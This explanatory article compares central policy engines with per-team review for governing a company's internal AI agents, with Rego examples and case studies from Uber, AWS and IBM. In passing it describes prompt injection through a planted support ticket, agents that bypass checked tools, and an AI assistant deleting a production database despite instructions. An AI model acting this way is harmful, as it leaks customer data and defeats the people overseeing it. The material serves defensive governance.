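# Central policy libraries versus per-team review for governing internal AI agents

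## What has to be decided when a company runs many agents

Governing internal AI agents means deciding what an organisation's own agents may do, checking that they do no more than that, and settling who is accountable when one of them causes harm. An internal AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and takes actions with the organisation's own tools and data. Its tasks can range from answering a question about holiday pay from the staff handbook to issuing refunds, changing code or moving files between departments.

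People use the word "agent" loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the big developers emphasize different things. OpenAI emphasizes that the system does a task independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own steps and use of tools. Anthropic's point is the harder one for anyone who has to approve such a system, because companies have run unattended programs for decades, but programs that choose their own next step are newer.

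Suppose a company has 400 agents spread roughly evenly across 40 product teams. One of the customer-support team's agents reads incoming tickets, looks up customers' records, and can send email. Even an ordinary agent like this raises nearly every question in the dispute over who should govern agents.

Four hundred is a modest number by the standards of 2026. In March, Microsoft could see more than 500,000 agents across its own organisation, according to its *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, which also announced the product that counts them. Fortune (2026) carried the same figure. But the number of agents alone is a poor guide to how much checking a company needs. Microsoft also reports that these agents produce a little over 65,000 responses a day for employees, or about one per agent every eight days, so on an average day more than four in five answered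 nobody. A smaller fleet can be much busier per agent. At Uber, some 1,500 agents active in a month make 60,000 runs a week, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*.

### Why nobody can settle an agent's conduct in advance

An ordinary program for the support desk would have a fixed route: fetch the ticket, fetch the record, fill in a template, send it. A reviewer can read those four steps and know what the program will do next week. With an agent the reviewer has no such list. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, build this into their definition: the language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the agent runs. They have seen routes of a handful of steps and routes of thousands. (Theirs is a conceptual paper without experiments, and Kaptein and Khan give the company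 Kyvvu as an affiliation, so a commercial interest may lie behind the argument.)

The support agent's job includes reading customer records and sending emails. If it reads a record and then emails the contents to a stranger, it has leaked data, and as Kaptein and colleagues point out, nobody could detect the leak by inspecting either step alone. The leak doesn't require a faulty design. Anyone can write to a support desk, so an attacker can submit a ticket with instructions to send an account history to a new address and hope that the agent follows them. This attack is called prompt injection. Removing either permission would stop the leak but would also stop the agent from doing its work.

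Agents also hand work to one another. Suppose the support agent passes a question about a disputed charge to an agent that the billing team owns. The answer includes billing data, which the support agent now holds alongside the ticket. Its next email may contain both, even though neither team broke its own rules. An agent that can write and run code could also write its own function for sending email and so bypass the email tool that somebody checks. Kaptein and colleagues considered this an emerging risk in March 2026, since most company agents then could not run code freely.

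An agent can take different routes through the same task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, many of them office chores such as finding an email, looking up the sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Over ten runs of a task, the models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tools. To score the similarity of two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from one. Two lists of four tools that differ in one place therefore score 0.75. The average was 0.87. For the arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a search phrase or a date, a score based on overlap was only 0.69. On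 deliberately vague tasks, and tickets from annoyed customers are often vague, it fell to 0.52.

Variation in the sequence of tool calls predicted whether a run failed, but variation in their arguments did not. That should reassure testers more than people who write rules, because a rule about where customer data may go depends on arguments such as the recipient of an email.

The models in that test are old, but newer ones still have the problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant work and simulated customer service, with five runs per task. Even with sampling randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it, the agents took similar kinds of action from run to run but in a varying order. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases.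 Order matters a good deal for the support agent, because an email it sends before opening a record cannot contain that record.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that recent models broke the rules of the customer-service test much less often than older ones, and that serious breaches were rare. So the support agent will probably behave well nearly all the time, but whoever approves it has seen only a sample of the conduct they are approving.

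### What the product, security and platform teams know and want

The support team is a product team, meaning it builds and runs something, including agents, for users or for a business function. It knows the work well enough to tell a generous refund from a wrong one. It also knows that customers lose access to old email accounts and write in from new ones, so a flat ban on unfamiliar addresses would block honest people every day. Its managers mostly reward it for closing tickets and shipping features.

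The security team knows how attackers work and what went wrong last time, and would think of the planted ticket within a minute of hearing what the agent can do. Managers blame this team for breaches and seldom thank it for an on-time launch, so it risks little by refusing.

The platform team builds and runs the shared tools that other teams build on: the login system, the database connections, and the environment where agents run. It can watch the traffic of all 400 agents and knows which controls would fail at that volume, but it may not know what a good answer to a support ticket looks like. It does well when its tools keep running and other teams choose to use them.

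These are tendencies, and a company can shift them by changing what it rewards. The consultancy BCG describes a similar tension between the demands of security and compliance and those of speed and productivity. It says governance teams that face complexity often fall back on documentation, review boards and manual sign-offs, which slow every team. BCG bases this on experience rather than measurement, and it sells help with setting up central agent controls, but the pattern it describes is what one would expect from the incentives.

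The difference in knowledge matters at least as much as the difference in rewards. In the customer-service test by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common breach across all the models was a wrong amount in a charge or refund. A security specialist reading the log might see a permitted tool, a real customer and a plausible amount, and miss the error. Someone from the support team would be more likely to notice it, but less likely to notice an attack.

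### Five jobs under one word

When people at the company argue that security should "govern" the agents, or that the teams should, they run together at least five jobs. For the support agent the jobs look like this:

| Job | What somebody has to decide or do | Who could take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | May the agent email an address that is not on the customer's record? | The security team, or the support team |
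| Granting exceptions | May it do so for two weeks during a product recall? | The security team, a senior manager, or the support team within limits |
| Enforcing the rules | Stop the forbidden email before it leaves | The platform team, in shared software, or the support team, in the agent's own code |
| Reviewing the agent | Is it fit to launch, and still fit after a change of model? | A colleague of the author, or someone outside the team |
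| Answering for an incident | Switch the agent off, tell the customers, pay for the repair | The support team, the security team, or an executive |

Writing a rule for an agent is easy to confuse with enforcing it, because the rule can be written in plain English. A policy is a rule on which actions an agent may take, under what conditions, and when a person must approve. The support team can put a policy such as "never send customer data to an unknown address" directly into the agent's instructions. Kaptein and colleagues observe that such an instruction makes a breach less likely but does not make one impossible. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding company, deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. There was no software between the agent and the database to enforce the rule. A platform team can provide that software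 as a gateway, a service that agents' calls to models or tools pass through so that the company can check and log them.

An exception is a recorded permission to depart from a policy, ideally with an owner and an end date. The power to grant exceptions can matter more than the power to write rules. Central rules are only advisory for the support team if it can exempt itself from any of them. But if only the security team can grant exceptions, 40 teams have to wait for it to answer their requests, and the recall may be over before the support team gets a reply.

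The agent will need further review after launch because the support team will change its model, instructions and tools. BCG also warns of agents that one team builds and another takes over, along with permissions that nobody reviewed for the new use. The number of agents is a separate problem. If one outside reviewer spent a day on each of the 400 agents, the first round would take nearly two working years, and the earliest reviews would be badly out of date by the end.

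Human approval of single actions combines several of the five jobs. Suppose that a person must approve every email with an attachment that the support agent sends. Someone on the security team wrote that rule, the platform team's gateway holds the email, and a support clerk reads and approves it. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the hard part is deciding when to ask for approval and what to show the person, since a large fleet of agents produces more requests than people can read carefully.

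The last thing to decide is who is accountable when an agent causes an incident. Suppose the support agent sends 200 customers' details to the wrong people. The support team owns the agent, the security team wrote the rule that failed to cover the case, and the email went out through the platform team's gateway. Each team can blame the other two. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, named such accountability gaps among the risks of agents in May, in a notice of guidance that it issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies of four other countries. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, recommends that companies allocate responsibilities clearly across decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

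A company can therefore handle one job centrally and the next locally. If each of the five jobs goes either to a central group or to the team that owns the agent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. With three kinds of team to choose from, there are 3⁵ = 243. Sharing jobs or treating risky agents differently from harmless ones would add more. Many of these arrangements would be foolish. For example, a team that must answer for every incident but has no say over rules, exceptions or enforcement will not accept that for long. But real companies do mix central and local control. At Uber, the owners of each internal service decide which of its tools agents can reach, while a central gateway polices the calls. The amount of review can also vary. In Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, simple read-only agents need none.

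Asking whether the hypothetical company should govern its agents centrally or locally is therefore too coarse, and the main proposals are best read as different ways of assigning the five jobs. Advocates of a central policy library want one group to maintain a shared, versioned set of rules, which software applies to all 400 agents. Under per-team review, the team that builds or owns an agent examines and approves it, and the reviewer is usually a colleague of the agent's author. Under federated governance, a central group sets minimum rules that bind every team, and the 40 teams decide the rest.

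## The case for a central policy library

Advocates of a central policy library want one shared rule on each issue instead of a separate rule from each team. If a company's 40 teams each have to write their own ban on agents sending customer data to strangers, some bans will cover attachments, others won't, and a few teams will forget to write one. When the security team learns of a new way to leak data through forwarded tickets, it has to explain the fix to all 40 teams and then check which ones have made it.

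The consultancy Bain argues that "a rule enforced by the platform applies to every agent, every time." A policy document works only when someone remembers to check it, and Bain doubts that assessments, forums and review boards can keep up with hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. Keeping the rule in one place also means that a correction reaches every agent without any team changing its code. Every decision leaves the same kind of record, so an investigator can search one log instead of 40.

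AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* is the fullest source for the technical argument. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and it sells the product in the title. Prompt injection can make a language model act against its owner's interests, so AWS treats the model as untrusted. The model can't send an email by itself. It can only request that the software around it run the email tool, and a check at that point works however badly the model has gone wrong.

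AWS grants that checks inside an agent's or a tool's own code are also fairly robust, but says they become hard to audit and manage when they are scattered across many tools. The support team could build a hard check into its own email tool and stop the planted ticket about as well as a central engine would. The case for a library therefore rests on easier upkeep and auditing, which matter more as the number of teams grows. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that companies that build each control separately end up with duplicated rules and uneven enforcement. Bain, AWS and Raghav's employer, SuperAgentX AI, all have something to sell here, but the complaint is plausible in a company with 40 teams.

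### Where policy as code came from

Policy as code means writing policies in a formal language, keeping them under version control, testing them, and letting software evaluate them. The practice is older than AI agents; XACML, a standard language for access rules, dates from 2003. Programmers have often written permission checks into each application, so changing a rule means changing the application. A policy engine performs these checks instead, receiving a proposed action and returning a decision such as allow, deny or ask a person. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* explains that this separation lets the people responsible for a policy read, change and distribute it without modifying the software it governs.

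Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with its own rule language, Rego. The "agent" in its name does not refer to AI. Torin Sandall and a co-founder of the company Styra created it in 2016 to handle permissions across cloud systems, according to Styra's *Open Policy Agent 101*. In April 2018 it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source cloud projects. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) announced its move to the foundation's top level. Shortly before version 1.0, more than 400 people had contributed code and thousands of organisations relied on it, according to Open Policy Agent's *OPA 1.0 is coming. Here's what you need to know*. In August 2025 OPA's creators and many of their Styra colleagues moved to Apple, which uses OPA to control access to its cloud services. OPA stayed with the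 foundation under the same licence, and Styra began handing over several of its tools, including one that builds sets of rules and delivers them to engines.

AWS made its own access-control language, Cedar, open source in May 2023 (AWS, *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control*, 2023). CNCF accepted Cedar in October 2025 at its entry level, Sandbox. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among the adopters. The version for agents became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

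Rego rules can work on any structured data and return any structured answer. AWS left loops and stored state out of Cedar, which lets software prove properties of a whole set of Cedar rules. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The edit looks stricter because it adds a condition, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis shows that the new rule is more permissive. The same analysis can find a permission that never applies because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. These checks can't show that anyone wanted a rule, but a shared library needs them more than a single team does because a mistake in the library reaches every agent.

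Most of OPA's track record comes from ordinary software. Much of it carries over to AI agents, because OPA evaluates a description of an action in the same way whether a program or a language model proposed the action. However, the description is less trustworthy when a model has filled in part of it.

### One email, step by step

Suppose the support agent has read a ticket and proposes to email an account history to an outside address. The call goes to the gateway, which holds it and sends the engine a short description:

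```json
{
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "recipient": "j.doe@example.net",
  "data_label": "customer"
}
```

These four values come from different places. The gateway identifies the agent from its login and the tool from the call. The recipient comes from the language model, so it may be wrong or suggested by an attacker. The label has to come from a system that tracks what kind of record the agent opened. AWS draws the same distinction in its discount example, where the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the model supplies the size of the order.

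The engine then evaluates its rules. A short version in Rego, covering only customer data, could look like this:

```rego
package agents.email

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
    input.data_label == "customer"
    input.recipient in data.known_addresses
}

decision := "ask" if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
    input.data_label == "customer"
    not input.recipient in data.known_addresses
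}
```

The `package` line gives the rules a path, so the gateway can request the value of `agents.email.decision`. The `default` line sets the decision to "deny" for any case the other rules don't cover, such as an email with a different label.

The block that starts with `decision := "allow" if {` sets the decision to "allow" only if every line inside the braces holds. Those lines check, in order, that the tool is the email tool, that the label is "customer", and that the recipient is in a list of known addresses. In Rego, `input` is what arrived with this request, and `data` in this case is information the company loaded into the engine beforehand. The "ask" block repeats the tool and label checks, then uses `not` to require that the recipient is not in the list.

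The address j.doe@example.net is not on the list, so the "allow" block does not match, the "ask" block does, and the engine returns "ask". The gateway keeps holding the email and shows it to a support clerk. It would have sent the email if the decision had been "allow", and returned an error to the agent if it had been "deny". This is less strict than blocking all email to unfamiliar addresses.

The decision also goes into a log. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, an entry includes an identifier, the time, the input, the result, and the revision of the rules in force. Someone investigating a leak in June can find out which version of the email rule applied in March. Because the input often contains personal data, the company can have the engine erase chosen fields, such as the recipient's address, before sending the entry. The company can also filter out whole classes of entries,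 and an engine with a rate limit drops entries that exceed the limit. So every decision leaves the same record only if someone configures the log that way.

The rule above fails if j.doe is a different customer of the same company. The address is on the list, so the engine will allow one customer's history to go to another. Fixing this requires a fifth field with the customer's number and a separate list of addresses for each customer. The number has to come from the ticket system, because an agent that has mixed up two customers would supply the wrong one.

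### Testing a rule and delivering it to every engine

A rule is a text file, so its author can propose a change, have a colleague read it, and run tests before anyone depends on it. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes a test as another small rule that supplies an invented input and compares the engine's decision with the expected one. For the email rule, one test would use a known address and expect "allow", and another would use an unknown address and expect "ask". If someone later deletes the "ask" block, the second test fails, showing which behaviour is missing. The tool can also list the lines that no test ran. Full coverage would not have revealed the gap involving the other customer, because tests can run every line even if nobody has thought of that case.

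One correction reaches all 400 agents through a central server. The company packs rules and data into an archive, which Open Policy Agent calls a bundle, and can label it with the identifier of the exact change in version control. It can run many policy engines, one next to each service that needs decisions, and each fetches the current bundle from the server. In the example configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, an engine checks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds and applies it without restarting. If the company signs its bundles, an engine that can't verify a signature keeps its old rules and reports the failure. Different engines will run different versions for some seconds after a release. That delay is tolerable for a refund limit and far shorter than waiting for 40 teams to each release new code, but a mistake would spread just as quickly.

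A new rule can also run on real traffic before it blocks anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes an engine that evaluates the draft rule on every request alongside the active rules but ignores the draft when it decides. The engine counts the requests that matched the draft and, more usefully, those where the draft would have changed the decision. Suppose the security team had drafted the flat ban on unfamiliar addresses and run it this way for a week. The log would have shown many customers who had lost access to an old email account, and the team could have changed "deny" to "ask" before annoying any of them. Once the count looks right, the team switches the rule on, and it can later return the rule to logging without deleting it.

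According to AWS, a sustained count of zero indicates that a rule won't block current traffic. It doesn't show that the rule would catch an attack, and a week's traffic may not include a job that an agent does at the end of each quarter. The engine also compares each draft with the active rules but not with other drafts, so two new rules that look harmless separately could still interact badly. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) suggests also running a fixed set of stored cases through the old and new rules and listing which ones become newly allowed, newly denied or newly subject to human review. Stored cases can include rare and hostile ones that a week of live traffic lacks.

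Few rules suit all 40 teams in exactly the same form. A refund of $300 may be routine for the billing team's agent and alarming for the support team's. Instead of two rules, the library can hold one with a blank in it:

```rego
decision := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount <= data.refund_limit[input.agent]
}
```

The last condition looks up the limit for whichever agent is making the request. The company might set 100 for the support agent and 500 for the billing agent. An agent with no entry fails the condition and gets the same default as before, "deny". OPA's bundles support this by letting shared rules sit beside a team's own rules and data. Cedar has similar templates, which the Japanese developer's walkthrough *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた* mentions while setting up an agent that may order office supplies for less than 5,000 yen. Who may set these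 values, and whether a team may add stricter rules, depends on how the company combines central and local control.

Writing such rules takes some programming skill, which most support managers lack. AWS lets an administrator describe the rule in English. A language model translates the description into Cedar, and other software checks that the tools and parameters it names exist and that the rule doesn't allow or deny everything. A rule with the wrong refund limit would pass these checks, so someone who knows the right limit still has to read the rule.

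### What IBM's policy layer adds, and what the tests measured

A gateway that answers only "allow", "deny" or "ask" does nothing to help an agent do the job properly. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe a policy layer that tries to do both. IBM built it into its open-source agent, CUGA, and it intervenes at five points:

- An *intent guard* blocks a forbidden request before the agent starts work on it.
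- A *playbook* adds step-by-step instructions for the task at hand to the agent's prompt.
- A *tool guide* adds advice or warnings to the descriptions of tools.
- A *tool approval* pauses the agent until a person agrees to a risky call.
- An *output formatter* puts the final answer into a required form.

In IBM's demonstration, a user tells the agent to delete every contact in the customer database, and the intent guard ends the run at once. In a second, hypothetical case, an attacker rewords a harmful request and gets past the guard. The agent writes code to drop a database, the layer finds the dangerous call in that code, and tool approval holds it for a person to review. This is a good argument for having more than one check, but it also shows the weakness of the guard, which recognises requests by keywords or similarity of meaning. When several policies are similar enough to a request,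 a language model picks among them, so this part of the layer is less predictable than a Rego rule.

Shlomov and colleagues tested the layer with three models on OAK, a benchmark of 27 insurance tasks, and BPO, a set of 26 back-office tasks. They measured the share of tasks the agent completed correctly and the number of tokens (pieces of text) the models processed.

| Tasks | Model | Success without policies | Success with policies | Tokens without → with |
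|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 26,200 → 40,000 |
| OAK | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28,200 → 44,000 |
| OAK | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 44,000 → 85,000 |
| BPO | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 3.7 million → 6.6 million |
| BPO | GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 2.7 million → 8.8 million |
| BPO | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 6.2 million → 9.0 million |

The gains are large, though they require roughly 1.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens. They are gains in task completion and don't measure how much harm the policies prevented. In a closer look at the 26 back-office tasks, GPT-OSS-120B completed an average of 12.0 with no policies, 18.7 with two and 20.3 with five. The paper's appendix lists four of those five policies as playbooks and the other as a tool guide, though the main text calls one of the playbooks an intent guard. None of the five sent a tool call to a person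 for approval.

One of the five policies lists the questions that no available tool can answer and instructs the agent to decline them, which fixed five tasks. Another warns the agent against using 19 unreliable tools. A third explains that a question about how many candidates the company "usually" gets calls for an average, 2,913 ÷ 40 ≈ 73, and not the total. The appendix matches each policy to the failures it addresses among the same 26 tasks, so the scores probably overstate how much the policies would help with new work. The policies also depend on knowledge of a particular job, which a product team has and a security team mostly lacks. IBM's results therefore support delivering written guidance to agents through shared software, but they provide little evidence about whether a central group should write it.

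Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested something closer to the email rule. Their engine denies an action if any rule forbids it, sends unfamiliar actions to a person, and requires evidence, such as an approved change record, before allowing certain others. They tested it on 60,000 synthetic cases from five fields, including healthcare and finance, and some of the cases contained false evidence. The engine's decisions were correct 98.9% of the time, and it never allowed an action it should have stopped. But the researchers generated the cases together with their correct answers, so the result mainly shows that an engine can apply clear rules consistently when the facts are already in the right form. Getting them into that form is much of the work in a company.

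### Uber's gateway and registry

Uber offers the best-documented example of central infrastructure for agents at a large scale. It has more than 10,000 internal services, each with its own interface and its own way of granting access. At first, every team that built an agent also built its own connections to these services, which produced hundreds of integrations that no other team could reuse. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's write-up of a talk by two Uber managers, the company had no standard way of building these connections and could not see which agents called what or which data they read. Engineers also had no way to find tools that someone had already vetted.

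Uber then put a gateway between its agents and its services, along with a registry that records the company's agents and tools. The connections follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. Uber generates many of these connections centrally. Software reads a service's existing interface definition, and a language model turns it into descriptions of tools that an agent can use. A later talk, AI Engineer's *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (2026), explained that the gateway also hosts connections to outside products such as Google, Slack and Jira and handles the exchange of login credentials.

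Central software also applies the security rules. Every change to the tools is a pull request, a proposed code change that others can inspect, and goes through a security scan before release. Agents must authenticate to reach sensitive data. A redaction service removes personal information from what the tools return. Other controls block agents from writing to critical services and log the calls that go through. Tools from outside vendors go through stricter checks than Uber's own.

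Service owners decide which of their tools agents may reach, and can improve the generated descriptions. Teams that build agents can give an agent only some of a service's tools, such as three out of thirty, and can fix a parameter's value so that the model doesn't have to guess it. A support team could use this to restrict an agent to one country's customer records. So Uber has centralised the path that calls take and the checks along it, while much of the knowledge about individual services stays with the people who run them.

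By the time of the later talk, the gateway offered more than 1,000 tools. Uber runs a separate gateway for requests to language models, which handles over 100 million requests a day from more than 800 internal projects. For each request, it records the user, project and team, and it redacts more than 20 types of personal information. Uber reports that these and its other checks take under 100 milliseconds, but doesn't say whether that holds for the slowest requests.

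These figures show that a central checkpoint can keep up with a large company's agents, but not that it makes the agents safer. Both accounts come from people who presented their own company's systems, and neither compares incidents before and after the gateway or counts the legitimate calls it blocks. It is also hard to tell how much of the appeal of Uber's gateway comes from its rules, because teams that use it no longer have to build their own connections.

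### What the engine misses

A policy engine can only decide on calls that reach it. AWS says its enforcement covers the tool traffic that companies route through its gateway. If the sales team buys a customer-management product with a built-in agent, that agent may run on the vendor's servers and use the vendor's own tools, in which case the company's gateway never receives its calls. The gateway also doesn't receive calls from an agent that an employee runs on a laptop and lets send email through the employee's own account. The company can narrow the gap by having its databases refuse any agent that doesn't come through the gateway, but that works only for systems it controls. Bain recommends a central registry of every agent, including pilots, because otherwise governance reaches only the most visible agents. However, someone still has to find the less visible ones before they can be registered.

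Labelling is a more ordinary problem and probably a more common one. The email rule depends on the word "customer" in the `data_label` field. That label is easy to supply for a record in the customer database, where everything is customer data. It is harder to supply for a ticket in which someone has pasted a card number, or for a recording of a phone call. Bain observes that most organisations have never managed documents, recordings and images as carefully as structured data. A cautious default blocks legitimate work when the label is missing, and a wrong label can let a leak through even if the rule runs correctly.

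The label also has to stay with the data when the agent rewrites it. Once the agent has summarised an account history, the email contains new text that no database has labelled. Software could copy the label from the record that the agent opened, but a rule that checks each request separately cannot take that earlier step into account. Standard Cedar rules have this limit, and AWS has since added Dogwood, a language for rules that depend on earlier steps, as AWS's *Temporal policies* explains.

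Some decisions are hard to write down as rules. A $100 limit on refunds is easy to state in Rego, but it is much harder to specify whether a customer whose parcel arrived late, and who has complained twice before, should get $90 or an apology. Kaptein and colleagues, who favour automated rules, accept that a person who can see everything an agent has done so far may exercise judgement that no such rule can replicate.

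Mohsenzadegan and colleagues met a version of this problem when they moved from synthetic cases to 150 based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people judged the cases separately and agreed on every one. The rule engines were more cautious than the two people, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to their answers. The model still isn't a good replacement for the engine, since an attacker can persuade a model in a way that doesn't work on a Rego rule. But the engine's caution creates extra work, because someone has to review each unnecessary "ask". For the $90 refund, that should be someone in the support team.

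## The case for review by the team that owns the agent

When the customer's parcel arrives late, the support agent proposes a $90 refund, and the policy engine allows it because the agent's limit is $100. A support clerk who opened the two earlier complaints would find that the customer is a small shop, that its contract already gives it a month-end credit for late deliveries, and that all three parcels went first to an address the shop left in the spring. Although the agent hasn't broken any rule, the refund pays the shop twice and leaves the old address in place, so the next parcel will be late as well.

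Advocates of per-team review have this kind of error in mind, and the customer-service test by Rabanser and colleagues showed that it is an ordinary one. They argue that the people who know the task, the data and the customers can best tell a harmful action from a useful one, and that a team watches an agent more closely if it is accountable for the agent.

A central library could add a rule against refunding customers who already get the credit. But somebody, usually someone in support, has to notice the problem first. By the time the rule is in force, the company may have changed its contracts.

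### Hayek and the person on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument from knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which attacked the idea that a central board could plan a whole economy. He granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands half idle or a ship with room in its hold. The people on the spot have this local knowledge, and it changes from day to day. It can't reach a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together things that may differ in ways that matter to the decision. A $100 limit on refunds also lumps different cases together when it treats the shop like every other customer with a late parcel.

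Hayek's distinction applies within a company, where the support team knows more about some things and the security team knows more about others. How prompt injection works is general knowledge, much the same for all 40 teams, and the security team has most of it. Which customers get a credit at the end of the month is local knowledge that the support team has.

Hayek also saw that people can't decide well on local facts alone. In a market, they get the other information they need through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without having to learn why. The support team has no similar signal that attackers began targeting ticket systems last week, so somebody in security has to tell them.

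Jensen and Meckling's *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* applies similar reasoning within firms. Specific knowledge is hard to transfer, so it is efficient to let the people who already have it make the decisions. But those people also have their own interests, so the firm needs a control system that motivates them to decide well. For AI agents, this means that a company that lets teams review their own agents still has to oversee those reviews.

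A newer objection is that AI makes local knowledge much cheaper to move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a firm with a headquarters and N local managers, and derive a condition under which central ownership of the firm's assets is sure to produce more value:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here K is the number of managers whose operations headquarters can process. Coordination of the assets by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the unmultiplied value that the manager could realise alone. With 40 managers and an α of 0.5, λ has to exceed about 6.1 if headquarters can follow only ten managers, but only about 1.5 if AI lets it follow all 40. The model assumes that all managers are alike and concerns ownership, so these thresholds are unsuitable for assigning agent reviews, but the direction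 of the effect is plausible.

One precedent is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used a system in the 1980s to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. A company today could have a language model read every contract and old ticket and flag the shop's credit before the refund goes out. That would reduce the support team's advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local people to keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, and perhaps in periods of turbulence. Local people would also keep it when nobody has written the relevant information down, for example if a support manager decided this morning to be generous with everyone affected by a warehouse flood.

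### What running a service teaches its builders

The slogan "You build it, you run it" sums up the argument from accountability in software. It comes from Gray's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, a 2006 interview with Amazon's chief technology officer. At Amazon, a single team decided what a service should do, designed it, built it and kept it running, whereas developers traditionally handed their software to a separate operations department and forgot about it. Vogels said that having developers run their own services had greatly improved quality, because they dealt with the daily operation and heard from customers.

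Vogels gave no figures for the improvement. The practice also depended on a strict common rule that teams could use each other's published interfaces but not access each other's databases directly. When Gray asked about headaches, Vogels said it was hard to make sure that separately built pieces work together.

The feedback that Vogels described works best for faults that somebody complains about. The support team will soon hear about an agent that sends rude emails, but it may never hear from the shop that received $90 too much, and a data leak can go unnoticed for months. So a team that is responsible for its agent still has to look for errors that nobody reports.

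Research on code ownership gives the idea some support. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, examined Windows Vista, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser. In all three, faults and failures were related to the main owner's share of the work and to the number of contributors with little expertise. But *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later Microsoft study, reports that a replication on open-source software raised doubts about the general idea. An "owner" in this research is usually whoever made the most changes to the code, so the findings are more about knowledge of a system than about who is blamed when it fails.

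### Reviewing the support agent

A good team review begins by stating what the agent is for and naming one person responsible for it. The purpose should be narrow enough to test, such as "answers questions about deliveries, issues refunds up to $100, and passes everything else to a clerk", rather than "helps customers". The owner should be a person, not a mailing list, because someone may have to switch the agent off outside working hours.

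Next the team goes through the agent's tools and removes those it doesn't need. Suppose a developer gave the agent a tool for exporting the customer list, used it for a test in March and forgot about it. Removing it costs nothing and closes the easiest way to leak everything at once. For each remaining tool, the team writes down what could go wrong and what it will do about it:

| Tool | What could go wrong | What the team decides |
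|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | The agent opens the record of another customer with the same name | Look up records by the customer number on the ticket |
| Send email | A planted ticket gets it to send an account history to a stranger | Keep the gateway's check on unfamiliar addresses |
| Issue refunds | It pays a customer who already gets a credit | Send refunds for contract customers to a clerk |
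| Change delivery addresses | A stranger redirects somebody else's parcel | Let the agent draft the change and a clerk confirm it |

The row on refunds is the one that most needs somebody from the support desk.

The team then tests the agent on real cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and suggests the support queue as one source. It includes an example test for a refund to a frustrated customer. Software checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket. A language model grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the company's policy.

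The shop's $90 refund could pass all of those checks. To catch it, the team needs a test in which the right answer is to correct the address and pay nothing. Anthropic advises including cases where the agent should hold back as well as cases where it should act, but only someone who knows about the credit would think of this case.

One run per case is too few because an agent's results vary between runs. An agent that handles a ticket correctly 95% of the time will pass most single runs, but its chance of passing ten out of ten is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Someone also has to read what the agent did. In one airline-booking test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and so failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. People who know the airline would have to judge whether it would welcome that solution.

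When the tests look right, a colleague of the agent's author reads the instructions, the table of tools and some of the test transcripts, then approves the whole package in the code repository. The approval record should include the exact model version, since the test results apply only to that version. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, likewise recommends peer review for ordinary software, recorded in the development platform and backed by automated tests.

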